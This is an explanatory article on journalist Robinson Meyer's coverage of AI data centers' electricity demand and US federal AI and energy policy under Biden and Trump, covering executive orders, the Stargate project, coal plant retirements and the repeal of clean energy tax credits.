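# Robinson Meyer on US federal AI and energy policy under Biden and Trump

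## Who is Robinson Meyer, and why does he treat AI as a question of energy policy?

Robinson Meyer is an American journalist who covers energy, climate change and technology. He is the founding executive editor of Heatmap News, a climate and energy site that started in 2023. He also hosts its podcast, *Shift Key*, and writes essays for the Opinion section of The New York Times. Much of his recent work is about data centers, which house the servers that run AI, and how the United States can supply them with electricity.

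Meyer came to the subject from technology reporting. He began writing for The Atlantic in 2011, according to Aspen Ideas Festival's *Robinson Meyer*, and later co-founded the magazine's climate section and wrote its climate newsletter. He recalled on a November 2026 episode of Heatmap's *Shift Key* that he was already touring data centers in 2015. Most of them were then in a few places, such as northern Virginia and the San Francisco Bay Area, and the public hardly noticed them.

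Meyer was worried about the power grid before the AI boom. *Unfortunately, I Care About Power Lines Now* (Meyer, 2021) argued that the country had to get much better at building transmission, the high-voltage lines that carry electricity over long distances. Developers had finished two of the seven major lines that President Obama tried to speed up in 2011. China had built more than 18,000 miles of ultra-high-voltage line since 2009, while the United States had built none.

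The data center boom added very large new customers to that same grid, where they compete with factories, electric cars and new homes for lines and power plants. Electricity prices also matter for the climate, because the main American plan for cutting emissions is to replace machines that burn fuel with electric ones. In *The Electricity Affordability Crisis Is Coming*, a Heatmap article from the summer of 2025, Meyer warned that people will be slower to switch if electricity is expensive. In a New York Times essay from the spring of 2026, excerpted in beSpacific's *It's the Age of Electricity and America Isn't Ready*, he called AI's power needs "a small part of a much bigger problem", namely an old grid and too little supply.

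### The doubts of 2024

Meyer was initially skeptical of claims about AI's demand for electricity. In 2024 he published an article in Heatmap titled "Is AI Really About to Devour All Our Energy?" and subtitled "There is precedent for this panic." According to getAbstract's summary, *Is AI Really About to Devour All Our Energy?*, he worried that inflated predictions from policymakers, technology executives and the press might themselves make climate change worse.

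Worries about AI's electricity use have a precedent from 1999, when Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that computers and the internet might use half of the grid's electricity within a decade. They estimated that computing already used 12% of electricity, but the share was nearer 3%. Much of the economy later moved online, yet total US electricity demand stayed flat for about two decades. Wonkette's *Will AI Eated All The Electricity And Are We DOOMED?* retells this history from a Heatmap piece. It does not name the piece's author, but the argument matches Meyer's. The Heatmap piece found "surprisingly little evidence" that AI in particular was pushing demand up, and argued that the greater danger was building too much of the wrong kind of power plant.

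On April 3, 2024, Meyer and his co-host Jesse Jenkins, a professor of energy systems engineering at Princeton, put the question to Jonathan Koomey. Koomey, an independent researcher on the energy use of computing, had been on the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory team that debunked the 1999 forecast. The description of the episode, Heatmap's *A Skeptic’s Take on AI and Energy Growth* (2024), raises the possibility that talk of soaring AI demand was a sales pitch for new gas plants. That suspicion had some basis, since a regulated utility generally profits from what it builds.

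Meyer's later recollections give two further reasons for doubt. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, was announcing new chips that would use 90% or even 99% less electricity, just as the first predictions of huge demand appeared. And he said in November 2026 that people in the field in mid-2024 had expected electricity use to grow mainly because of ordinary economic growth, new factories and electric vehicles.

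These were respectable reasons, since better hardware did much to keep the decades after 1999 flat. But the precedent could support a forecast only if efficiency kept improving faster than demand for computing grew, and nobody could tell from the history whether it would.

### What overtook them

The figures that follow depend on the difference between power and energy. Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, measured in watts. Energy is power multiplied by time. A data center that draws 1 gigawatt (a billion watts) around the clock uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours, over the 8,760 hours in a year. If it averages 80% of its full draw, it uses about 7 terawatt-hours. The grid needs enough lines and plants to meet the demand for power at the busiest hour, and the energy used over the year determines how much fuel those plants burn.

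Between 2024 and the summer of 2025, Meyer's fear shifted from overbuilding to shortage and rising bills. By March 2025, the description of a *Shift Key* episode, Heatmap's *What’s Really Holding Back New Data Centers* (2025), said that anyone who wanted a cleaner grid soon had "to care about data centers". The guest was Peter Freed, who had directed energy strategy at Meta from 2014 to 2024. That summer, in the affordability article, Meyer wrote that electricity demand was rising for the first time in a generation. He cited a federal projection of 1.7% growth, against 0.1% a year between 2005 and 2020.

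Meyer also laid out what he called a bear case for growth in electricity demand. He imagined speculators asking several utilities for power for the same project, so that each utility included it in its forecast even though only one could get the customer. Some of that demand would disappear once developers built or abandoned their sites. He added that data centers were the largest source of new demand but made up less than half of it, so growth would fade away only if the country also had fewer electric cars, canceled factories and a mild recession.

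Koomey had not changed his mind. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (2025), which he co-wrote and Nvidia paid for, found no evidence of exploding demand at the national level. The following month he was still questioning the predictions on another energy podcast (Latitude Media, *A skeptic's take on AI electricity load growth*).

The argument that efficient chips would limit AI's electricity use held up worst. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to need far less electricity than its American rivals, and analysts began to debate the Jevons paradox, in which people can use so much more of a thing when it gets cheaper that total consumption rises. A year later Meyer asked Freed what had happened. Freed answered, in the February 2026 transcript from Heatmap, that chips and algorithms had become much more efficient but AI's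 consumption had kept climbing, if anything faster. He was speaking from experience in the industry and offered no measurements, but figures for investment and construction were consistent with his answer. Meyer put that year's investment in data centers at $600 billion to $700 billion. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy use, monitors building sites by satellite. Its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the capacity of specialized AI data centers more than tripled in 18 months.

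Data centers of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity worldwide in 2025, according to Enlit World's April 2026 article "AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds". The IEA expects that to double to about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, as Asianet Newsable reported in November 2026 in "IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030". The increase equals the yearly use of nearly sixty 1-gigawatt data centers running constantly at full power.

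US figures are less complete, partly because operators dislike disclosing their electricity use. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that AI computing drew tens of gigawatts worldwide in mid-2026, comparable to New York state's peak demand. A large share of that is in the United States, where AI, excluding data centers' other work, accounts for a few percent of yearly electricity use, well below air conditioning at 12%. The demand is also concentrated in certain states. Aldern (2026), in *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring*, reports on a Harvard-led study of hyperscale facilities, the very large sites that the biggest technology companies favor. These facilities use 10% or more of all the electricity sold in at least four states.

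On November 23, 2026, Meyer opened *Shift Key* by recalling the Koomey interview and telling listeners "how wrong I was". In his written introduction, Heatmap's *How AI Ate the American Economy* (2026), he writes that AI and its energy use "have exploded onto the American economy", and cites the IEA's projection that AI data centers will drive 75% of the coming increase. What companies have already built and connected to power is stronger evidence than this projection, since the scare of 1999 was also a projection. His retraction is also consistent with his essay from the spring, because AI can be a few percent of national consumption and still be the fastest-growing part, in places that never planned for it.

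### Where his evidence comes from

Meyer reports and interviews, and he relies on other people's models rather than building his own forecasts. In 2025 he wrote that the Republican tax law would raise household electricity bills by $165 a year by the end of the decade. Though he told readers about the connection, that number, his best-known figure on the law, came from the REPEAT Project at Princeton, which his co-host Jenkins leads.

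Heatmap also collects data. Its subscription service, Heatmap Pro, tracks energy and data center projects across the country, including which go ahead, which stall and how neighbors respond. A Heatmap poll that circulated widely in the summer of 2026 found that 75% of Americans would oppose a data center near their home, a shift of more than 40 points in a year. Heatmap also runs the Electricity Price Hub with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The hub provides monthly estimates of household rates and bills for each utility back to 2021, according to Heatmap's *Shift Key with Robinson Meyer*. This work resembles the COVID Tracking Project, the volunteer count of state pandemic data that Meyer co-founded in 2020 and that two presidential administrations used, according to Climate One's *Robinson Meyer*.

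Project data of this kind show well what developers propose and where they fail, but they are a poor guide to how much electricity will be used. Freed thinks maybe 10% of proposed projects will become complete data center campuses. Many of Meyer's guests, including Freed, make their living advising the industry, which gives them knowledge outsiders lack but also clients whose interests may influence their views.

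### Getting connected, and who pays

A developer who wants grid power applies to the local utility. The utility studies whether its lines and substations can carry the new demand and whether there is enough generation to meet it, and works out what it must add. They sign a supply agreement, and the developer waits for the construction. Power plants go through a similar process, known as the interconnection queue, which climate analysts have complained about for years. Meyer considers the queue for large customers "even more broken". In some places, he wrote, it amounts to an Excel file in which projects move up and down with local politics.

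Observers disagree about how much of the trouble is a lack of electricity and how much is a lack of ways to deliver it. Meyer's Times essay stresses short supply. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the country has the electricity but cannot get it to the sites. Freed doubts that power will be the main obstacle, because developers are installing gas generators of every size on their own land, mostly for use until they are connected to the grid. He hears more about shortages of electricians and transformers.

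Utilities have a legal "obligation to serve" present and expected customers, as Brookings' *Why AI demand for energy will continue to increase* explains, so they cannot simply turn data centers away. When a utility builds a line or a plant, state regulators normally let it recover the cost, plus a return for its investors, through customers' rates over several decades. They also decide how to divide that cost among households, businesses and industry. If a utility builds for a data center that never opens, its other customers may have to pay. If it builds too little, prices jump and reliability suffers. Errors in demand forecasts are therefore expensive, and the forecasts change. PJM, the largest US grid operator, lowered its growth forecast in January 2026 after a run of upward revisions across the industry, according to Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Planning the grid in an age of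 uncertain demand growth*.

Household electricity bills rose by roughly 27% between 2019 and 2024, compared with about 19% for commercial and industrial customers. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Electricity affordability and load growth* attributes part of the gap to methods of dividing costs that have long favored large users. Further increases are coming, as investor-owned utilities requested $18 billion in 2025, the most since the mid-1980s, and regulators approved about two thirds of what utilities requested.

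Tax credits make new power plants cheaper to build. A credit reduces a company's tax bill dollar for dollar. Suppose a solar farm costs $100 million and qualifies for a 30% credit. Its owner pays $30 million less in tax, which cuts the cost of construction to $70 million and lets the owner sell the electricity for less. Other credits pay a set amount for each kilowatt-hour a plant generates. Banks count on this money when they decide whether to lend, so doubt about a credit can stop a project even while the credit is still law. Meyer raised this worry after Congress cut short many of the clean energy credits in July 2025.

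Congress writes the tax code, and federal agencies control federal land. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale power markets and interstate transmission rates, and approves interstate gas pipeline routes. States regulate what customers pay and, for the most part, where power plants go. Towns and counties control zoning for data centers. A dispute can involve more than one of these authorities. Allison Clements, a FERC commissioner until June 2024, told Meyer about a case from her last weeks there, in which Amazon wanted to run a data center directly off the Susquehanna power plant in Pennsylvania. Opponents objected that the data center would avoid charges that every other customer on the grid pays.

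Local governments can block a project even when it seems attractive. Clements described Hayden, a Colorado town of 2,300 people that is losing its coal plant. The plant's property taxes provide more than half of the school system's funding and over 75% of the fire station's budget. When a couple of prospective data center developers visited, the town imposed a six-month moratorium. Zoning is often the biggest hurdle for a data center, Clements said, and the permitting bill now before Congress, BAAJA, would leave zoning to local governments.

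## How did Biden and Trump each plan to power AI, and what came of the plans?

President Joe Biden's plan for AI's electricity relied on leasing federal land, which Washington can do even though it cannot rezone a town. On January 14, 2025, six days before he left office, he signed Executive Order 14141. It directed the Defense and Energy Departments to lease sites to companies for "gigawatt-scale" data centers, according to E&E News' *Biden executive order opens up federal tracts to data centers*. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies on how to use their existing powers. It cannot change a statute, and the next president can revoke it.

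### Biden's offer of federal land

The leases were for "frontier" data centers, able to develop AI models about as capable as the best of their time. *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) set a very fast timetable. Each department had until February 28 to find at least three suitable sites, if possible. The departments would invite proposals by March 31 and announce winners by June 30. Companies would aim to start construction by January 1, 2026, and have the data centers running at full capacity by the end of 2027.

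Biden told the departments to favor land near high-voltage lines with spare capacity, and to avoid wetlands, endangered species and places with persistently dirty air. Sites that met these criteria would need fewer permits, and he wanted each chosen site fully permitted by the end of 2025. The Interior Department would look for federal land for clean power plants and designate at least five zones for geothermal energy, which uses heat from underground.

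The main condition was that a company that won a lease had to obtain enough new clean generation to cover the data center's planned electricity needs. Nuclear, geothermal, hydroelectric, wind and solar power qualified, as did fossil fuel plants that capture at least 90% of their carbon dioxide and store it permanently. The new supply also had to match the data center's use hour by hour, and the grid had to be able to deliver it there.

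Hourly matching is much harder than matching over a year. Suppose a 1-gigawatt data center runs constantly, and its owner buys the power from 4 gigawatts of solar panels that average a quarter of their maximum output. Over the year the panels produce as much electricity as the data center uses, but at night they produce nothing, so another plant, often gas-fired, has to run. Under Biden's rule the owner would have needed batteries, nuclear power or some other clean source for those hours.

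Companies would also pay all costs, including environmental reviews, new transmission lines, eventual dismantling and market rent for the land. Biden (2025), in *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership*, promised the effort would not impose "any new costs on American families". Other conditions had little to do with energy. Companies had to follow federal security standards, let the government's AI Safety Institute help evaluate their models, plan to offer spare computing to startups, and buy some American-made chips or help a factory qualify to make them.

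A developer could avoid these conditions by building on private land, so the offer made sense only if a federal site could get electricity sooner. Developers care far more about getting power quickly than about its price or access to land, according to CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, and in Northern Virginia they wait up to seven years for a supply. If the federal sites had good grid connections ready, the conditions might have been worth accepting; otherwise, Biden was offering land, which developers did not especially need.

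President Donald Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI safety on his first day in office, January 20, 2025, but left the infrastructure order in force until July 23, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, a copy of federal law with notes. Every deadline for finding sites and choosing winners fell in those six months, when the officials responsible worked for a president with different plans, so the outcome cannot show whether the clean power condition would have put developers off.

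### The energy emergency and Stargate

Trump announced "a national energy emergency" in his inaugural address and promised to "drill, baby, drill" (NPR, *Trump declared a "national energy emergency." Now what?*, 2025). The declaration gave agencies special powers to speed up permits for fossil fuel projects and cut back environmental protections, according to *Hot Air Buffoon*, a newsletter from the progressive outlet Crooked Media. Reporter Maxine Joselow said on the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Reporters Roundtable* that the experts she spoke to largely saw the declaration as symbolic, because the country was already producing record amounts of oil and gas. Record production is a good reason to doubt a fuel emergency, but it doesn't show whether the grid had enough power plants and lines, which was the problem for data centers.

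On January 21 Trump hosted the announcement of Stargate, a company that planned to spend $500 billion on AI data centers over four years. The heads of three firms joined him: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Oracle, a cloud computing company; and SoftBank, a Japanese investor. The three firms and MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi, were the first to put in equity. Just Security reported that SoftBank took financial responsibility and that OpenAI would run the operation.

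The government put in no money. Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, said in GZERO Media's *What Stargate means for Donald Trump, OpenAI, and Silicon Valley* that the event was mostly about "branding it with the White House imprimatur". Oracle's data center complex in Abilene, Texas, which featured in the announcement, had been under construction since the previous year. Fortune (2025) pointed out that it was unclear where the $500 billion would come from. Elon Musk, then a close adviser to Trump, posted, "They don't actually have the money."

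Trump did offer help with electricity. In remarks that Scientific American quoted, he said the companies would have to produce a lot of it and his administration would "make it possible for them to get that production done very easily". He did not explain how at the time.

Meyer and Jenkins went through the new administration's energy policies agency by agency on *Shift Key* that spring. *The Early Lessons of Trump’s ‘Energy Dominance’*, Heatmap's description of the episode, lists "potential points of incoherence or disagreement" among their topics. In another episode, a March 2025 interview with Freed, they discussed whether AI could, in Heatmap's words, "prompt an accidental return to coal".

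### Keeping old coal plants open

In April 2025 Trump signed several orders meant to revive the coal industry. Among other things, they told the Energy Department to use emergency powers to keep coal plants open. Section 202 of the Federal Power Act allows the energy secretary, in a war or an emergency, to let a plant run temporarily when it otherwise could not. Trump's first administration had used it in 2017 for two coal units in Virginia, Heatmap reported. Two years later the grid operator PJM told the department that a new transmission line had made the arrangement unnecessary, and the units closed.

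Trump said he would save the Cholla Generating Station in Arizona. Its co-owner, Arizona Public Service, replied that Cholla had already stopped generating and that the utility had bought replacement power.

Owners planned to retire 12.3 gigawatts of coal plants in 2025, about two thirds of the capacity due to close that year. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies saw "logic to delaying coal retirements" where large new customers such as data centers needed the power. But Rob Gramlich, president of the consultancy Grid Strategies and a contributor to Heatmap, said that cheap natural gas had killed coal and that nothing in the orders changed the economics. Energy Innovation, a research group, has found that almost every coal plant costs more to run than the wind, solar and storage that could replace it. According to *Powering the AI Race*, by the environmental law group Earthjustice, old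 coal plants are also slow to start, stop and adjust, which makes them a poor fit for data centers' changeable demand.

These arguments are strong against investing in coal but weaker against running an existing plant for another year or two, because the plant already has a grid connection and its replacement may still be waiting for one. Seaver Wang of the Breakthrough Institute doubted that anybody would invest because of the orders, though Heatmap noted that higher demand or looser rules might keep existing plants open for a few more years. But each delay keeps a plant open only a little longer, at a high running cost, and adds no new supply.

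### The plan and order of July 2025

On July 23, 2025, the administration published its AI Action Plan, a list of recommendations, and Trump signed Executive Order 14318, which gives agencies instructions on data center permits.

The plan's infrastructure chapter, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), opens with the claim that "American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s" while China has built quickly. That exaggerates how long the stagnation lasted. The White House's *Achieving Energy Dominance to Power American Prosperity* (2026), a chapter of the president's 2026 economic report, describes only "more than a decade" of near-zero growth in electricity demand before the present rise.

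The administration's first goals for the grid were to prevent the "premature decommissioning" of important power plants and to draw on backup generators when demand peaks. Utility Dive linked the goal of keeping plants open to the delays in coal plant closures that the administration had already arranged. The administration also wanted to make better use of existing lines and find ways for large customers to cut their consumption at critical hours. It wanted to give "reliable, dispatchable power sources" priority for new connections and to support advanced geothermal and nuclear power. The plan's grid chapter mentions neither wind nor solar.

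The case for dispatchable power rests on the hours when demand is hardest to meet. Data centers run day and night, so a grid operator has to serve them even on a still evening after sunset. A gas plant with fuel can run then, while a solar farm needs batteries. *Boom or bust?*, a paper from the conservative think tank American Experiment, cites a warning from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which monitors the grid. It expected an elevated risk of blackouts in much of the Midwest under extreme conditions in summer 2025, partly because solar and wind were meeting more of the demand. The White House expects demand to grow by 2% or more a year over the next decade, which would make it even harder to supply enough power in those hours.

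This is a good reason to value plants that can run on command and to be careful about closing them, but it doesn't justify building less wind and solar, which save fuel whenever they run and free gas plants for when they are needed. The administration was obstructing wind and solar at the time.

The two presidents' orders differ as follows.

| | Biden, January 2025 | Trump, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
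| Land | Competitive leases on Defense and Energy Department sites; Interior Department land for clean power | Interior and Energy Department sites; competitive leases on military bases; formerly polluted land |
| Permitting | Sites with few obstacles, with all approvals by the end of 2025 | More exemptions from environmental review; looser rules under pollution laws |
| Power source | New clean power that matches use hour by hour | Gas, coal, nuclear, geothermal and other dispatchable power |
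| Who pays | Companies pay every cost | Companies, possibly with federal loans, grants or tax incentives |

Trump's order also covers projects outside federal land. It applies to AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and to the pipelines, power equipment and factories that supply them. A project can qualify if it has $500 million of committed investment, adds 100 megawatts of demand, protects national security, or if one of four cabinet secretaries designates it.

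Most of the order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), is about environmental review. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of their major actions before they act. Agencies can skip the detailed study for types of action that normally do little harm, known as categorical exclusions, and Trump told them to find or create such exclusions for data center projects. He also told them to presume that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not by itself make the project a major federal action. A $10 billion data center could then take a $4.9 billion federal loan without an environmental review, unless it also needed a federal permit or federal land.

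Other sections tell the Environmental Protection Agency to change air, water and toxic waste rules that affect these projects. Wildlife agencies are to assess ten years of common construction work together, where they might otherwise have considered each project separately.

Little of this could happen quickly. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond warned in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order to Facilitate Data Center Development* that many of the changes require agencies to rewrite regulations, a long process that will probably draw lawsuits. Paige Lambermont, a fellow at a conservative think tank, supported broad permitting reform but thought the White House could not deliver it alone. "Only so much of this can be done by executive power alone," she said in a comment on the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump’s AI action plan calls for dispatchable resources and grid upgrades*.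 She wanted Congress to amend NEPA, the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act.

The order lists gas turbines, equipment for coal, nuclear and geothermal power, and "any other dispatchable baseload energy sources". Batteries will probably qualify in many cases, according to the National Law Review. The order does not list wind turbines or solar panels. A data center can still buy solar power, but the solar farm is much less likely to get the faster permits or financial help.

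Trump also dropped Biden's requirement that companies pay every cost, and put nothing similar in its place. He later addressed the effect on household bills with a voluntary pledge.

Some analysts doubted that the plan would produce much electricity soon. John Miller of the investment bank TD Cowen wrote that it "introduces no new policy recommendations" to relieve the main short-term constraints on powering data centers, partly because state and local governments control many of those constraints. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan overlooks industry’s looming power crisis* (2025), which quoted his note, also reported that on the day the White House released the plan, it withdrew nearly $5 billion in funding from one of the country's largest transmission projects. The developer said it would go ahead with private money.

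Bank of America expected electricity demand to grow 2.5% a year over the next decade, almost five times the rate of the previous decade, according to E&E News' *Trump’s AI plan meets a stressed American electric grid*. Miller's criticism seems right about new supply. The parts of the plan that could help within a year or two were the least ambitious, such as running old plants longer and asking large customers to use less power when demand peaks.

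### What Stargate built

By September 2025, Stargate had plans for $400 billion in investment and roughly 7 gigawatts of capacity, according to Marshall's *Trump-Backed ‘Stargate’ Project Unveils Plans For 5 AI Sites* (2025). The following April, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) used satellite images and company announcements to check progress at seven US sites. Together, the sites should exceed 9 gigawatts, comparable to New York City's peak demand.

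| Site | Planned capacity (gigawatts) | Expected completion | Power source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 (0.6 already running) | Third quarter of 2026 | On-site gas and grid |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Late 2028 | On-site gas |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Late 2028 | On-site gas |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | Late 2028 | On-site, type unknown |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Late 2028 | Grid |
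| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Late 2028 | Grid |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 | Unknown | Grid |

Only about 6% of the planned capacity was running, all of it in Abilene. The three sites that use on-site gas account for more than half of the planned total. Epoch AI attributes the choice to long queues for grid connections, and expects it to save time but raise costs. Under Biden's program, those gas plants would have counted as clean only if they captured their carbon dioxide.

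The grid sites have different power plans. In Port Washington the developer plans to get 70% of the power from solar, wind and batteries. In Saline Township the utility DTE Energy will supply all the power, and the project is also paying for a battery system. In January 2026 OpenAI promised to "pay its own way" on energy at Stargate sites, if necessary by funding new power plants and transmission lines, according to Energy Central's *OpenAI unveils plan to keep data-center energy costs in check*. Biden wanted to make a similar commitment a condition of leases, but the government can't enforce OpenAI's promise.

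The construction dates also cast doubt on Biden's schedule, which allowed two years from groundbreaking to full operation. Work at five of the large Stargate sites began between summer 2025 and early 2026, and none is expected to be complete before late 2028, roughly three years later. These sites are among the best-funded data centers in the world, and none has to match its power use with clean electricity every hour.

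So Musk was too dismissive, since companies are now building at nearly every site, but the full $500 billion is still a plan. Epoch AI expects financing and equipment to be difficult to obtain at this scale. OpenAI has dropped its plan to expand the Abilene site to 2.1 gigawatts, and Microsoft has taken an adjacent 900-megawatt site. Lordstown has banned further data centers, and the Michigan project faces local opposition.

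It is hard to credit federal policy with much of this. The Abilene project began under Biden, before either president had a plan for powering AI, and the companies chose gas to avoid a queue that neither president's order shortened.

### Few takers for federal land

Both presidents offered federal land for data centers, but hardly any developers have taken it. Heatmap reported that more than 2,800 data centers were in development in November 2026, and that fewer than 1% of proposed projects were for federal land. Conservation advocates had found just 17 applications to build on Bureau of Land Management property. The bureau, part of the Interior Department, manages much of the West's public land.

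Cost is one likely reason. Many federal sites would need new energy and construction infrastructure that could cost as much as the data center itself, according to an October 2026 review by the research organization RAND. A remote site with no power line doesn't help a developer who needs to build quickly, even if the land is cheap and the permits are fast.

The administration's push for such projects has sometimes caused conflict with nearby communities. In the summer of 2026, Boulder City, Nevada, blocked a data center, and the Bureau of Land Management then sought to let the developer build on federal land next to the city. In McCracken County, Kentucky, local officials supported a data center on federal land but lost the leverage to negotiate a strong community benefits agreement. In such a contract, a developer promises benefits such as jobs or money in return for local support. On private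 land, a county can usually bargain with its power to refuse a permit.

The Boulder City case suggests that federal land, though expensive for most developers to build on, may be the only nearby site left for a developer that has already lost a local vote. Neither president advertised this use of federal land.

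## Why did Meyer think repealing clean energy tax credits would hurt the AI build-out?

Meyer thought repeal would slow the construction of wind, solar and battery projects, the quickest sources of new electricity, just as data centers needed more of it. Biden's Inflation Reduction Act (IRA) offered tax credits for low-carbon power plants. Democrats passed it in 2022, before the AI boom, as a climate and economic development law. By May 2025, Meyer said, it had "really become essential to the AI story".

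Meyer was speaking on his and Jenkins's *Shift Key* episode *How the GOP Megabill Would Reshape the U.S. Energy Economy*, about the Republican tax bill then before the House. He also wrote two Heatmap articles on the subject that year, "The GOP Tax Bill Is a Dangerous Gamble at a Precarious Moment" and the affordability article from the summer.

### From scarce turbines to higher bills

Meyer's argument starts with growing demand for electricity. Jenkins projected that US electricity use would grow by 2.5% to 3.7% a year, rates last seen in the 1960s or 1970s. He expected data centers to add about 250 terawatt-hours of yearly consumption by 2030 and 400 by 2035, and electric vehicles to add a similar amount by 2035.

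Utilities would normally meet much of that growth with gas plants. But Meyer wrote in the affordability article that manufacturers had already sold almost all the large gas turbines they could make before the end of the decade. Gas was also likely to get scarcer in the US, because North America's capacity to export liquefied natural gas was due to double between 2024 and 2028. Trump's tariffs were raising the price of copper and steel for the grid.

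That left wind, solar and batteries, which already made up most of the new power capacity the country was building. Solar farms are relatively easy to site and quick to finish, Jenkins said. But wind developers were adding only 7 or 8 gigawatts a year, about half the pace of 2020 and 2021, because they struggled to get permits and grid connections.

In most of the country, power plants compete in auctions to supply electricity. Wind and solar farms burn no fuel, so they can bid very low and displace plants that cost more to run. Jenkins estimated that the credits let developers build about twice as many wind and solar farms as they otherwise would. Without the credits, grid operators would have to use more power from existing coal plants, and prices would rise. Meyer pointed out that this effect would grow as more projects went unbuilt.

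Higher electricity prices alone would hardly slow AI. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, a 1-gigawatt data center running constantly would spend about $700 million a year on electricity. Jenkins cited an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group that full repeal would raise industrial electricity rates by 7% to 12% by 2035. A 12% increase would cost that data center another $84 million a year, which is small compared with the investment of more than $50 billion per gigawatt implied by Stargate's plans in September 2025.

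A shortage would be a much bigger problem, because developers care most about how soon they can get power. Jenkins made this point more forcefully than Meyer. He said slower growth in supply would "absolutely impede our competitiveness in the AI race", and that AI companies should tell Congress so.

### The House bill and the final law

The IRA was meant to keep its main power plant credits until the country had largely cleaned up its electricity. The House Ways and Means Committee's draft of May 2025 would have phased them out between 2029 and the early 2030s. Three other provisions would have made them hard to use long before then:

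- **A deadline for finishing.** The credit would depend on when a plant began operating. A permitting delay could therefore shrink or wipe out the credit for a wind or solar project planned for 2027 or 2028, according to Axios' *GOP readies its IRA sledgehammer* (2025).
- **Limits on foreign suppliers.** A project could lose its whole credit over ties to China, including Chinese parts.
- **No more selling of credits.** Under the IRA, a developer that owed too little tax to use a credit could sell it to another company. Meyer said sellers got about 90 cents on the dollar, against 80 to 85 cents under the older way of raising money from credits.

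Meyer called the limits on foreign suppliers "a major, major poison pill". He read the draft to mean that a single Chinese bolt could disqualify an entire project. Developers often cannot tell where such parts come from, and Jenkins added that developers apply for loans before choosing all their suppliers, so banks could not count on the credit.

Meyer also expected the credits to expire before the Treasury Department finished writing the detailed rules. Trump's first administration took nearly three years to finish simpler rules for carbon capture credits, according to Rhodium Group's *Ways and Means Brings the Hammer Down on Energy Credits*.

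The House restored the right to sell credits before passing the bill. But Rhodium judged in *House-Passed One Big Beautiful Bill Act Deepens Cuts to Clean Energy* that as soon as the limits on suppliers took effect, they would still end the main credits in practice.

Trump signed the final version, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act (OBBBA), on July 4, 2025. It treats wind and solar much more harshly than other clean power, as Rhodium Group's *What Passage of the "One Big Beautiful Bill" Means for US Energy* explains. To qualify for the tax credits, wind and solar projects had to start construction by July 4, 2026, or begin operating by the end of 2027. The first deadline has passed, so a developer starting a solar farm today has about a year to finish it. Batteries, nuclear plants and geothermal plants can get the full credit until a phaseout begins at the end of 2032.

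This was a partial win for Meyer, who had urged Congress in an op-ed and several Heatmap articles to keep the credits for nuclear and geothermal power. The final law also softened the rule on Chinese parts by looking at their share of a project's costs, so a single Chinese bolt no longer disqualifies a project. The restrictions are still complicated. Tax experts called them a "maze", according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Promise and Peril of Foreign Entity Restrictions*, which notes that Congress put no such limits on fossil fuel subsidies.

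### Obstruction outside the tax code

The administration was also blocking wind and solar projects directly. On his first day back in office, Trump paused new federal approvals for wind farms. In April 2025 the Interior Department ordered the Norwegian company Equinor to stop building Empire Wind, an offshore project near New York, and let work resume a month later. A senator who opposed the tax bill called the Equinor case part of a "larger pattern of clean energy destruction" in a speech in the Congressional Record (2025). That July the Interior Department began requiring the secretary's office to approve many routine wind and solar decisions.

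Days after signing OBBBA, Trump told the Treasury to "strictly enforce" the end of the wind and solar credits, which could mean a narrower definition of starting construction. Under the Treasury's August guidance, most developers could no longer qualify just by spending 5% of a project's cost, but they could still qualify by doing physical work.

The new deadlines make such delays far more expensive. Suppose a $100 million solar farm expects a $30 million credit and plans to open in November 2027. If a federal official holds up a permit for three months, the farm opens in 2028 and loses all $30 million, unless it started construction in time.

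### How much clean power would repeal cost?

Jenkins's REPEAT Project modeled the choices before Congress in May 2025. One scenario kept every Biden-era policy. Another removed only the regulations and unspent grants that Trump could cancel himself, and a third also ended all the IRA's tax credits after 2025. Rhodium later modeled the final law. In July 2026 Meyer interviewed Lily Bermel, a visiting fellow at Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, about her report *Glass Half Full*, which used projections from the research group Energy Innovation.

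| | REPEAT, May 2025 | Rhodium, July 2025 | Bermel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | All Biden-era policies against full repeal | IRA credits against the final law, with major pollution rules gone in both cases | IRA and power plant pollution rules against the final law without those rules |
| New clean power capacity | Roughly halved | More than halved, 2025–2035 | Down 26% over about a decade |
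| Emissions | Over 1 billion tons higher in 2035 | 315–574 million tons higher in 2035 | A third of the expected cuts in the power sector lost |

REPEAT's emissions figure is the highest partly because it includes the loss of the pollution rules. Jenkins attributed almost half a billion tons of the increase in 2035 to the loss of power plant rules alone. Rhodium left those rules out of both its cases, so its estimate is a better guide to the effect of the tax law.

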